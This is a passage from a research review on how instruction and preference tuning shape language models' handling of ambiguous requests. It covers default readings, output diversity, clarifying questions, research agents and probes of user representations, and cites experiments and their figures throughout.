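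Such scepticism is useful when a user is wrong about a fact, but users know best what they mean. Evidence of what they mean is also often brief, like the single word "colour". Neither experiment tested whether tuned models discount short cues about intent as they discount short factual claims. If they do, they will keep their default readings too often.

### Describing the alternatives but giving only one

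A model can have information about several possibilities even if its answers show only one. In its main experiments, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* gave GPT-4o a set of options with stated probabilities and asked it 200 times, in separate calls, to pick one according to those probabilities. When the five options were equally likely, it picked the same one 94.3% of the time. When option A had a stated probability of 70% and option B 30%, it always picked A. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100 with no other instructions, it answered 42 in 78% of calls.

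GPT-4o was accurate when asked to describe a distribution instead of sampling from it. Error here is the share of probability that would have to move to match the target. Across five tasks, the error averaged 0.52 when the model picked one option per call and 0.03 when it wrote out the probabilities. The targets were in the prompt, so describing them took little knowledge. A better test used 100 questions from American opinion surveys, with the real responses as the target. The error was 0.46 when the model answered separately as 100 imaginary respondents and 0.22 when it was asked once for the distribution of answers.

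Tuning makes the sampling problem worse. Average error rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. For OLMo-2, it rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after instruction tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Further training of a Qwen base model on code, without instructions, did not cause a similar increase. Adding more of the weight changes from instruction tuning to a base model produced larger errors. Because error rose after supervised instruction tuning alone, preference tuning can't be the whole cause.

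For the football question, these results mean that a tuned model could answer about American football every time and still have accurate information about how many users mean soccer. Its uniform answers wouldn't show that tuning had removed that information.

A model can give the same answer every time and still revise that answer when the probabilities change. When the researchers swapped the probabilities so that B had 70%, GPT-4o switched from always picking A to always picking B. An experiment that measures only how varied a model's answers are would not detect this revision, because GPT-4o's answers were equally uniform before and after the swap.

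But some of the variation came from shuffling the options and rewording the survey questions between calls, which shouldn't matter. These changes altered the imaginary respondents' answers and lowered the error from 0.46 to 0.36. The order of the options isn't evidence of what a respondent thinks, so a model that relied only on its prior and the evidence wouldn't have changed its answers when the order changed.

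### Variety of output and the "Artificial Hivemind"

The best-known claims about uniform answers concern open-ended requests, which have many good responses. "Write a metaphor about time" is open-ended but not ambiguous, since a model can compare time to a river or to a thief and have understood the request either way. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) studied open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots, after rewriting ambiguous ones to make them clear. Its results therefore concern how varied the models' outputs are rather than how models interpret ambiguous requests.

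Researchers collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 requests and used a standard program to score how similar the responses were in meaning, with a maximum score of 1. For 25 leading models, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page, word for word. The models' metaphors for time appeared to fall into two groups, a larger one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers.

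Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) challenged these conclusions in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* The original baseline was responses to unrelated requests, whose similarity is only about 0.11. But any two sensible answers to the same request share a subject and much of their vocabulary. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, the typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs scored above 0.8.

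They also rejected the claim that the responses fall into two groups. Of 2,150 responses from the original study, 90% compared time to a river, only 3% used an image related to weaving, and the rest used many rarer images. Time also drew some of the least varied responses of the 12 subjects they tried. The original study had no human responses for comparison, although people have been comparing time to a river since Heraclitus.

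A smaller effect remains, since pairs of responses in the original study had similarity scores above 0.8 about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. The responses do concentrate on rivers, and newer models had almost the same average similarity. It is still unclear whether people would give more varied answers.

In the reanalysis, asking for unexpected imagery, or for something other than what most models would write, reduced the share of responses with the most common idea from 48% to about 35%. These figures exclude responses that were too hard to classify, which became more frequent. Instructions can therefore make models use a default metaphor somewhat less often, though the number of different ideas did not clearly increase.

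Another finding by Jiang and colleagues, which the reanalysis didn't test, matters more for preference tuning. They had 25 people rate each of 750 responses and compare the responses in each of 500 pairs. Scores from reward models and from language models acting as judges matched the average human rating less well when people disagreed about a response, or when several responses were about equally good. Some of this drop is a statistical effect of the selection, because average ratings are harder to match when they are close together than when they vary widely. Even so, a reward model seems to be least reliable where people disagree, and RLHF can turn its small errors there into strong preferences in the tuned model.

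Skobelev and colleagues compared models with people on other tasks and found that the models' responses were sometimes too similar and sometimes too varied. They asked four small tuned models to answer survey questions as members of particular demographic groups. For three of them, two of the model's answers matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the answers of two real people from the same group, while the fourth came close to the human level. On programming problems, both Gemma models wrote programs that were less varied than people's, while both Qwen models wrote more varied ones.

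Further supervised training on human data moved the models towards the human level of variety, whether they started above or below it, as the paper's proof predicts. On the surveys, every model was typically within 10% of the human level after about 3,000 examples, although small amounts of data first made one model much too uniform. But a model with the right amount of variety could still give its answers to the wrong people. For the football question, a model that chose American football at random 70% of the time would match the users' variety perfectly while ignoring the spelling "colour".

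A developer can also set the amount of variety directly. Dierking and colleagues add a penalty to the RLHF objective when the mix of perspectives in a model's answers departs from a chosen target. For a single prompt, they prove that the best policy gives each perspective s a share

p(s) ∝ p_RLHF(s)^(1−α) · q(s)^α

where p_RLHF is the share under ordinary RLHF, q is the target share, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. If RLHF would give American football 99% and the target is 70%, α = 0.5 brings it down to about 94%. Whether the method also preserves steerability is an open question.

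### Riddles without the trick

One recent experiment tests whether models change their reading of a question. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the second "Sunday" to "Monday". The question still sounds like a riddle, but the answer is now just that Monday comes after Sunday.

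They made 30 such pairs and asked nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each question ten times. Another 100 people answered six questions each.

| | Correct on real riddles | Correct on altered riddles | Looked for a trick in real riddles | Looked for a trick in altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% | 82.7% | 49.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | 63.3% | 11.6% |

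All nine models did worse on the altered versions, and 90.8% of their errors there came from looking for a trick. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on them. The models were tested with extended reasoning off and now have successors, so current assistants may do better.

Fascendini and colleagues conclude that the models respond to how a problem looks instead of what it requires. The last two columns suggest that the models also revised their assumption, though they started from a stronger one and revised it less than people did. The altered words reduced the odds of looking for a trick by a factor of about 5 for the models and 13 for the people. These figures are rough because they combine many questions and use answers in place of probabilities.

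Strongly expecting a trick could even be reasonable. Suppose that 99 of every 100 people who begin a question this way are repeating the riddle, and that 1% of those 99 write "Monday" by mistake. About one person would be misquoting the riddle and one would be asking the literal question, so a question with "Monday" in it is about equally likely to be either. The researchers reply that this reasoning still leaves out whether the question needs a trick. The best answer would probably explain the literal solution and mention the riddle, but the prompt called for one definitive answer.

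Tuning may have little to do with these errors. The original riddles are common on the web, so the models had probably seen them in pretraining. The models could reproduce up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word when given the first 40% of each one. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This fits a default learned from seeing the same text many times, which could happen even if annotators had not preferred clever answers.

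The experiment can't rule out a contribution from tuning, though, because all nine models were tuned. Riddles may have appeared among the training examples, or tuning may have strengthened a weaker tendency in the base models. Researchers could test this on OLMo-2, whose developers released a version from each stage of training, by comparing how often each version answers the altered riddles as if they contained a trick.

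## Tests of whether models ask, assume or answer several readings

A strong default reading does less harm if the assistant checks it. When a request has several readings, an assistant can ask which one the user meant, assume one, or answer more than one. An accurate prior over intent would help it choose, because a question is most useful when the most likely reading could easily be wrong. But Su and Cardie found that models seldom ask, even about questions they can identify as ambiguous. Researchers have since looked for the cause in the training data and tried to measure the harm from not asking.

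### Questions in ordinary conversation

People check their understanding as they talk. In one English lesson, a student says she is the leader of her class, and the teacher asks, "Oh, like a head girl?" Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) call such moves *grounding acts* in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*. They studied clarifying questions like the teacher's, follow-up questions that ask for more information, and acknowledgments such as "I see".

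One study used 100 conversations from each of three settings: emotional support, English teaching and appeals for charitable donations. At each of the human expert's turns, GPT-3.5 was given the conversation so far and asked to write the next message. Its messages were on average 77.5% less likely than the expert's to contain a grounding act, such as a clarifying question. Clarifying questions were uncommon even among people. The teachers asked them in just under 4% of their messages, while GPT-3.5 asked them in 0.6% of its teaching messages and never in the other two settings.

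To see which stage of training mattered, Shaikh and colleagues tuned a small open model, Mistral 7B, first with SFT and then with DPO. They saved ten versions during each stage and measured how well each version's grounding acts matched people's, after correcting for chance. More SFT had no measurable effect, though the earliest version had already been through a tenth of the SFT, so the comparison would miss any change caused by the first examples. More DPO lowered agreement on all three acts, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.89.

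A possible reason is that in UltraFeedback, the dataset for the DPO stage, 13.77% of the preferred responses contained a question, compared with 18.35% of the rejected ones. This fits the explanation Zhang and colleagues suggested for why models answer at once. However, the count includes every kind of question, so some of those in the rejected responses may have been pointless offers of more help.

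An AI model made the judgments in UltraFeedback, so the dataset's bias against questions might not reflect human preferences. But Shaikh and colleagues also examined Llama models that other researchers had trained on human feedback. Agreement with people fell in these models too, by 39% after a common form of RLHF and by 42.5% after DPO, and the models used grounding acts somewhat less often.

Lower agreement also doesn't necessarily mean fewer questions. The table shows the Mistral results for emotional support, with agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

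| Grounding act | Rate, people | Rate, SFT | Rate, DPO | Agreement, SFT | Agreement, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | 27.9% | 20.0% | 16.0% | 18.5 | 15.3 |
| Acknowledgment | 12.9% | 12.1% | 19.1% | 26.9 | 19.3 |
| Clarifying question | 3.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 12.4 | 9.8 |

After DPO, the model acknowledged people more often and asked slightly more clarifying questions, but it did both at different moments than the human supporters did. There were too few clarifying questions for the increase to mean much. Still, the experiment doesn't support the idea that DPO taught this model to stop asking what people meant.

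Getting a model to ask questions at the right time is harder than getting it to ask more of them. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to ask questions where necessary, the share of its messages with follow-up questions rose from 11% to 42%, compared with 28% for people. It also began to ask clarifying questions, but these coincided with people's clarifying questions less often than expected by chance.

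### A simulated user who has one reading in mind

Agreement with a human expert is an indirect measure, because an expert may have several good ways to respond. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) instead tested models with a simulated user who means one specific thing. One example is "How many goals did Ronaldo score?", which could be about Cristiano Ronaldo of Portugal or Ronaldo Nazário of Brazil. For each reading, the simulated user has a short list of the details that distinguish it from the others.

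If the model answers for the wrong player, the user corrects it. If it asks which player, the user says. If it asks about anything that isn't on the list, the user tells it to use its best judgment. The conversation continues until the answer fits the user's reading, up to a limit of ten turns. The researchers count three kinds of error:

- An *incorrect assumption* is a detail that the user has to correct because the model got it wrong without asking.
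- A *repeated clarification* is a question about something that the model has already asked about or the user has already settled.
- An *irrelevant clarification* is a question about something that makes no difference to this user. It counts for less early in the conversation, when many readings are still open.

A conversation with none of these errors is *clean*. On AmbigQA, a collection of ambiguous factual questions, 30.5% of Claude Opus 4.6's conversations and 31.8% of GPT-5.4's were clean. Both models, which now have successors, mostly answered immediately. Dutta and colleagues then tested GPT-5.4 with an instruction to ask about every ambiguity, and with a longer set of rules they had refined by reviewing 600 conversations.

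| GPT-5.4 on AmbigQA | No instruction | Told to ask | Refined rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean conversations | 31.8% | 24.6% | 39.5% |
| Incorrect assumptions per conversation | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Repeated clarifications | 0.12 | 1.83 | 0.15 |
| Irrelevant clarifications | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| Turns | 1.9 | 4.2 | 2.1 |

Telling GPT-5.4 to ask clarifying questions removed about two thirds of its incorrect assumptions, but conversations became more than twice as long and fewer of them were clean. In some, the user had already explained which sense of "why" they meant, but the model kept dividing that sense into finer ones. Asking worked better for requests to draw a chart from a table of data, where the same instruction raised the share of clean conversations from 19.9% to 29.6% and added only half a turn. This is probably because the table's columns limit the possible readings.

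Two of the refined rules are hard to follow together. One is not to ask about anything that has a clear conventional default, and the other is not to assume the best-known reading when a less common one is possible. To follow both, a model must estimate how much more common the best-known reading is, which requires a prior over intent.

The test gives no credit for covering several readings in one reply. OpenAI's rules recommend such replies for ambiguous questions, and this approach did best in the football example. Dutta and colleagues treat such a reply as a series of separate assumptions. For AmbigQA, they also asked for a final answer of one or two words, which leaves little room to answer for both Ronaldos.

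### What a score of 31% means

Dutta and colleagues describe one kind of incorrect assumption, the "default entity trap", in which a model chooses the globally dominant reading, such as the United States over the United Kingdom or a film over a radio programme. They give examples but no counts, and measuring a national default would require an audit that compares countries directly.

The overall scores can't measure one either. The AmbigQA test has 1,142 questions with 3,649 readings between them, and the researchers ran one conversation for each reading. The opening question is the same whichever reading the simulated user has in mind. A model that always answers immediately, and always gives the same valid reading of a given question, is therefore right the first time in exactly one conversation per question. Its share of clean conversations is

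1,142 / 3,649 ≈ 31%

It gets this score by always choosing the most common reading, but always choosing the rarest would give the same score. Choosing at random would also give 31% on average, because a question with four readings produces four conversations, each with a one in four chance of success. The scores of 30.5% and 31.8% are about what any model would get by making one sensible guess per question.

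If 90% of the people who ask about Ronaldo's goals meant Cristiano Ronaldo, a model that always assumed so would be right about 90% of them. But it would succeed in only half of the test conversations, the same as a model that always answered about the Brazilian Ronaldo. To find out whether the models' guesses match the usual meaning, researchers would have to weight each conversation by how many real users intend that reading.

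The chart results are more informative. The test had 747 requests with 2,251 listed readings in total, so one valid guess per request would score 33%. All four models scored between 16% and 20%. Their first charts must often have fitted none of the listed readings, which is a mistake however those readings are weighted.

### Research agents that fill in the gaps

A wrong guess wastes a few seconds in the Ronaldo example, but far more time when the assistant is a *deep research agent*, a system that runs many searches and then writes a long report with citations. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied three such agents in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*: DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch, and GPT-5.4 with search tools.

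The study began with three junior researchers, who used DR Tulu for two weeks and reworded their questions until the reports satisfied them. In 176 of 203 pairs of first and final questions, the final version included information that the first lacked. Of these 176 first questions, 45% lacked scope, such as a period or a population, 37% lacked a technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer, with some lacking more than one. A model then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three existing benchmarks. Agents wrote reports on the full and shortened versions, and a judge scored both reports against the full question.

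When all three kinds of information were missing, average scores fell by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and the benchmark. The citations supported the reports' claims about as well as before. A user could therefore receive a well-sourced report on a question they didn't mean to ask, with no sign of the problem in its references.

GPT-5.4 asked for clarification on 13% to 18% of these heavily shortened questions, and the other two agents on 2% or fewer. In eight of the nine combinations of agent and benchmark, most responses gave no sign that anything was missing. GPT-5.4 asked more often when more information was missing. On the benchmark ResearchQA, it never asked when only a preference was missing, but it asked 1.7% of the time when the scope was missing, 9.5% when technical terms were missing, and 18.1% when everything was missing.

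DR Tulu's default reading was wrong in one report and right in another. One question was about treating bleeding after tonsil surgery with inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding. When the rewriting removed the mention of surgery, the report was mostly about patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. In the other question, the rewriting replaced "sodium hydroxide" with "a base" and "zeolite" with "a mineral adsorbent". The report discussed sodium hydroxide and zeolites anyway, and its score rose from 0.59 to 0.84.

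Wen and colleagues conclude that the agents fill gaps from priors learned in training because, after the questions were shortened, a larger share of the words in the agents' searches didn't come from the question, earlier searches or documents already found. But a vague question also has fewer specific words to copy, so this share could rise even if the agent assumed nothing new. The study also didn't test base models, so it can't show whether the missing details came from tuning or pretraining.

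In three of the four ways of shortening the questions, responses that stated an assumption lost more quality than responses that showed no awareness of a gap. This is weak evidence against stating assumptions because, as Wen and colleagues suggest, the agents may have noticed mainly the serious gaps, where any guess was likely to fail. A stated assumption also lets the reader spot a misreading early, and the scores don't measure that benefit. Leaving a gap unmentioned doesn't always lower the score, however. DR Tulu's report on treating eczema still got full marks after the words "moderate-to-severe" were removed from the question.

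### Training the opposite habit

Although some preference data may discourage questions, *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration, with simulated users, that other data can encourage them. GPT-4 wrote an ideal reply for each user, with full knowledge of that user's tastes. A small tuned model without access to those tastes then questioned the user. The researchers kept the conversations that most raised the probability of the ideal reply and trained the model on them. After two rounds, its replies beat the original model's on 72% of tasks. The training also had to include final replies, because a model trained only on questions can lose its ability to answer.

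Ellinger and Groh (2025), in *It Depends*, used DPO, the method that had lowered agreement in the Mistral experiment. In their test, called SharedRef, a conversation mentions three things, for example a helicopter, an owl and a drum, and the user then asks, "Why can it fly?" Drums can't fly, but "it" could mean either the helicopter or the owl. Before the training, Llama 3.1 8B nearly always answered outright, and only 13.46% of its responses were correct by the test's rules. After DPO on 1,388 pairs of responses, 96.45% were correct. Almost all of the training conversations were about flying, while the test questions were about other properties, such as being able to swim or being made of wood, so what the model learned was not limited to questions about flying.

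The rules counted any clarifying question as correct, though, so a model that replied "Which one do you mean?" to everything would have scored 100%. The trained model asked for clarification 60% of the time and hedged 36% of the time. A stricter measure is the share of responses that mentioned both possible things and left out the impossible one. By Ellinger and Groh's figures, that share rose from about 4% to 41%, still a large improvement.

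The trained model also asked for clarification and hedged more when only one thing fitted the user's question, as in a conversation about a helicopter and a drum. Only nine of the 1,388 training pairs came from such conversations, so the model had little chance to learn when a clarifying question was unnecessary.

Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a model to answer several readings of an ambiguous request at once. A request for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget" might apply the budget to both genres or only to thrillers. Their model, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, lists up to five readings and answers each. They trained it by reinforcement learning with two rewards. On an ambiguous request, the reward is the share of the valid answers that the model includes. On a clear request, it is the share of the model's answers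 that are right, so adding two unnecessary answers to a correct one cuts the reward to a third.

The table shows results on Ambrosia, a set of requests for database queries. "All readings covered" is the share of ambiguous requests for which the model gave every valid answer.

| Model | All readings covered | Share of answers right, clear requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, instructions only | 3.8% | 18.8% |
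| GPT-5.4, instructions only | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, supervised training | 58.8% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3 4B, reinforcement learning | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| The same, without rebalanced data | 9.2% | 81.7% |

GPT-5.4 was given only instructions, while the small model was trained on similar requests, so the comparison doesn't show that the small model is generally better at detecting ambiguity. Some of the skill did carry over to a different set of database requests, where the small model covered every reading 49.1% of the time, compared with 38.2% for a much larger Qwen3 model given only instructions.

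The last row of the table is the most direct evidence of where the single-answer habit comes from. The original training data had 2,380 clear requests and 1,026 ambiguous ones. Saparina and Lapata repeated the ambiguous ones until they outnumbered the clear ones by three to one. When they skipped this step, most of the requests had one right answer, and the model learned to give only one. Coverage fell from 74.1% to 9.2%, even though the rewards were the same.

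The rebalancing made answers to clear questions less accurate on a different task, answering questions about a passage of text. The rebalanced model covered every reading of 61.0% of the ambiguous questions, but only 40.7% of the answers it gave to clear questions were right. Without rebalancing, those figures were 15.5% and 82.1%.

These results, together with the nine clear conversations in the SharedRef training data, suggest that a model learns from the mix of training examples how often a request needs more than one reading. InstructGPT could have learned this the same way, since its annotators skipped the least clear prompts, even if none of the annotators disliked clarifying questions.

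Neither experiment taught a model which meanings are usual. The reinforcement learning reward gives equal credit for every valid reading, so the model learns the valid readings but not their probabilities. It may list a reading that one user in a thousand intends alongside one that nearly everyone intends, and leave the user to find the right answer.

### When asking is wasteful

Whether a model should ask depends on how likely its best guess is to be wrong and how much a wrong guess would cost. Let p be the probability of the likeliest reading, L the user's loss from an answer to the wrong reading, and c the cost of a clarifying question in time and patience. A guess costs (1 − p) · L on average, and a question costs c every time. Asking is better than guessing only if

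(1 − p) · L > c, which means p < 1 − c/L

In the football example, the user loses 10 points if the answer is about the wrong sport. If having to answer a clarifying question loses the user 2 points, the assistant should ask rather than guess when p is below 80%. At 70%, guessing loses 3 points on average, compared with 2 for asking. At 95%, guessing loses only 0.5 points on average, so asking every user would lose four times as many points as guessing.

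For football, the assistant never has a good reason to ask, because an answer that covers both sports has a penalty of only 1 and is better than asking at every value of p. Covering both is also better than guessing when p is below the 90% threshold calculated earlier.

Asking is the best choice when answering every reading would take a lot of work. Suppose a misdirected research report wastes 30 minutes and a question takes the user 30 seconds. Guessing is then better than asking only if the agent's confidence in its reading is above 1 − 0.5/30, or about 98%, and writing a second report for the other reading would take far more time than asking. These times are invented, but with similar times, an agent that is 90% sure what the user wants should still ask.

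The same rule explains why quick answers do well in the test by Dutta and colleagues. Their simulated user notices every wrong assumption and corrects it in one message, so a wrong guess adds one exchange, the same as a question. L therefore equals c, the threshold is zero, and guessing first keeps the conversation shortest whenever the guess has any chance of being right. A real user might never notice that the number of goals belongs to the other Ronaldo, and the error would then go uncorrected.

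An overconfident prior leads a model to undervalue clarifying questions. Suppose tuning has raised a model's probability that "football" means American football to 99%, while only 70% of users mean that. If a wrong guess carries a penalty of 10, the model's probabilities give guessing an expected penalty of 0.1, far below the penalty for asking or for answering both readings. The true expected penalty is 3. A model that never asks may therefore be choosing sensibly from a bad prior, or it may have no prior and only a habit of answering.

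An experimenter could distinguish a habit from a weighing of risk by changing the stakes but not the request, for instance by telling the model how serious a mistake would be. A habit would persist at any stakes. A model that weighs the risk should begin to ask once L is large enough, and the value of L at which it starts would give an estimate of its prior. If the penalty for asking is 2 and the model starts asking when the penalty for a mistake reaches 20, it is acting as if p were 90%. None of these studies varied the stakes in this way.

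### What questions do to the people who answer them

The drawbacks of asking a question also include its effect on how carefully people read the answer. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock and arranging its installation. Each decision came with three stated requirements and some preferences left open. Half of the participants answered two questions about their preferences before they saw a recommendation, and the other half saw one straight away.

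The researchers assembled each recommendation from paragraphs that language models had generated in advance. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which were designed to break a stated requirement. In one, the assistant chose a lock that the user could install themselves, as they wanted, but it would take two weeks to arrive and the deadline was one week.

| | No questions | Questions first |
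|---|---|---|
| Felt that the assistant understood what mattered (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Time spent reviewing the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |

As intended, participants who answered the questions asked for changes on grounds of taste less often, in 11% of cases compared with 19% without questions. But they also checked less and accepted more of the flawed recommendations. They pointed out the planted flaw in 30% of cases, compared with 38% without questions, though this difference could be due to chance.

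People who had answered questions were also more likely to accept a flawed recommendation when the flaw concerned a topic the assistant had asked about (60%) than when it was elsewhere (43%). Zheng and colleagues think that answering a question may make people feel that the topic is settled. They suggest that people may instead look less closely at a passage that matches the preference they have just expressed. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

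A developer who judged clarifying questions by user satisfaction would see only their benefits. Preference tuning on satisfaction ratings could reward asking them, the reverse of the pattern in UltraFeedback, even as users caught fewer of the assistant's other mistakes.

For participants who got no questions, the researchers filled in the open preferences at random. The experiment therefore compares asking with random guessing, and a model with a good prior would do better than random. If most people would rather have someone else install the lock, an assistant that assumed so would please most of them without asking. Adding a third group, whose recommendations followed the most common preferences, would show how much asking improves on a good default.

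## Evidence from model internals and from simulated users

An assistant that can tell who is writing needs to ask less often what they mean. For "How long is a football game?", the user's country would usually show which sport they mean. A model's answers don't directly show whether it tracks this kind of information, so several research groups have looked for a representation of the user inside the network. Models that simulate users provide another kind of evidence, because a model that has learned what people usually want should be able to write the requests they send.

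### Reading user attributes with probes

As a model processes a conversation, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers for every token. A *linear probe* multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · h))

Here h is the list of numbers and w is the list of weights. Training adjusts the weights until p is high for conversations with, say, older users and low for other conversations. The probe is too simple to compute much itself, so if it succeeds, the network must already contain the information in an accessible form.

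Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal activity of Llama-2-Chat-13B, a tuned model that is now very old. They had no real conversations labelled with these attributes, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write 13,900 conversations with imaginary users, each meant to reflect a given user attribute. After each conversation they added an unfinished sentence such as "I think the gender of this user is" and trained the probes on the network's activity at that point. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on new conversations. Accuracy generally rose in later layers, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that the probes weren't simply picking up the raw text.

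Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested how well a simple classifier does with the raw text alone. Garg trained it on counts of the words, word pairs and short runs of letters in the same conversations, without using a language model.

| Attribute | Always guessing the commonest category | Word and letter counts | Best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 98% |
| Gender | 50% | 92% | 94% |
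| Education | 33% | 97% | 96% |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 96% | 97% |

The differences between the last two columns are within the margin of error. Counts from the user's messages alone worked about as well, so the clues were in what the simulated users wrote. Some clues were specific to the model that wrote the conversations, since a classifier trained on GPT-3.5's conversations was only 76% to 90% accurate on Llama-2-Chat's.

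The same check can also support a probe. Other researchers had trained probes only on number comparisons to recognise true statements, and these were 97% accurate on Spanish–English translations. Garg's word classifier, trained on the same comparisons, scored 49%, no better than chance. Garg concludes that the published accuracies for user attributes can't establish that Llama-2-Chat has a model of its user, but they don't show that it lacks one.

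Chen and colleagues also tested their probes on 19 real people. After six turns, the probes identified age, gender and education correctly 78% of the time. This is weak evidence because the participants were so similar: all 19 had degrees, 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women. Someone who guessed "adult, college-educated, female" every time would have been right about 86% of the time, assuming that neither of the two older participants was over 64.

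### Does steering escape the objection?

Chen and colleagues used probes to change a model's answers, which a word counter that predicts a user's age can't do. They added a multiple of a probe's weights to the network's activity while it answered. For each attribute, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They generated two answers to each question with opposite settings and asked GPT-4 to match the answers to the settings. It succeeded on 93% to 100% of the questions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In one example, the model originally suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but claimed that there were no direct flights when the user's status was set to low.

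Garg's objection does not apply to the steering results, which show that the network contains directions that affect its answers. The results are weaker evidence that these directions represent the user. A direction learned from conversations with imaginary women might make any text associated with women more likely, whoever the model is talking to. Steering also forces the network into a state it might not enter in an ordinary conversation.

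The study with real people gives weak evidence that the model does enter such states. One man complained that the model kept suggesting dresses, and the probe classified him as female at the time. Chen and colleagues saw several similar cases, in which the probe's wrong classification matched the model's behaviour. But the words of the conversation could have caused both. A better test would remove the direction during an ordinary conversation and check whether the model stopped suggesting dresses.

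Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, looked for a representation of what a model assumes about its user, whether or not the assumptions are true. They showed a model a conversation, asked it multiple-choice questions about the user and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. They compressed its internal activity into 128 numbers and inserted these into a second copy of the model that hadn't seen the conversation. They trained the compression until the second copy gave the same answers as the first, so the 128 numbers had to carry the first copy's assumptions about the user.

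Editing these numbers, for example from male to female, flipped 78% of the answers of a tuned Llama 3.1 8B. Ordinary steering of the same strength flipped 21%, and a random change flipped 13%. But the edits also changed 37% of the answers about other attributes. The comparison also favours the new method, because Holmov and colleagues had trained it on the same kind of multiple-choice question. The edits' effects on behaviour outside these questions, including a film recommendation and the protagonist of a story, are more persuasive. Changing the model's representation of the user's intentions changed whether it refused the same request.

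### Miso soup, beer and stated identities

Garg suggests testing user probes on conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the attribute. This is difficult because the model can infer the attribute only from the wording. A more practical test is to train a probe on one kind of clue and apply it to another, as with the number comparisons and translations.

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, ran a test of this sort on tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They trained probes only on introductions, only some of which stated an attribute ("Hello I am a 16-year-old"). They then built 14,000 conversations from templates. After the introduction, the simulated user asked for advice six times, either about neutral things such as bread or about things stereotypically linked to a group, such as miso soup or beer. A classifier based on word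 counts from the introductions could not have linked miso soup to a group.

When users hadn't stated their race but mentioned things stereotypically linked to Asian people, the probe on Gemma classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% when the topics were neutral. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero. When asked directly about the user's attributes, the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. But when one of these users asked Llama for a story about attending a festival "from my culture", it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

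Some users stated one identity and then mentioned interests associated with another. Suppose a user says he is a man, which men are 1,000 times as likely to say as women, and then mentions six interests that are each twice as common among women. If the odds start out even and the interests are independent, the odds that the user is a woman are 64 to 1,000, a probability of about 6%. A model that weighed the evidence properly would stay with the stated identity. But for white and non-binary users, among others, Gemma's probe chose the group associated with the interests in 56% to 74% of conversations and the stated group in 24% to 39%. Llama's probe gave the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time.

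In the earlier survey experiments, tuned models often underused evidence about a person, but here weak evidence outweighed an explicit statement. This may be partly because the statement's influence weakened as the conversation went on. Even with neutral topics, the stated gender still had the highest probability in Gemma at the end of only 69% of conversations.

Neplenbroek and colleagues also tried to correct the models by steering. Steering towards the group a user had stated worked well, but at high strength the answers degenerated into just the group's name. This looks more like pushing a concept into the text than correcting a belief about the user. When users had stated nothing, steering towards "no information" made the models mention the stereotyped group even more often in their stories and advice. If the probe had found the internal state that causes those mentions, steering should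 have made them less frequent.

Probes of this kind may also miss much of what a model assumes in ordinary use. Holmov and colleagues trained similar probes on explicit statements and scored them from 0 to 1. The probes scored 0.98 to 0.99 on other statements of the same kind, but only 0.39 to 0.43 at predicting the models' own answers about users in natural conversations. Probes on the 128 numbers scored 0.66 to 0.68 on the natural conversations, though training on such conversations gave them an advantage.

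### Guessing from a question alone

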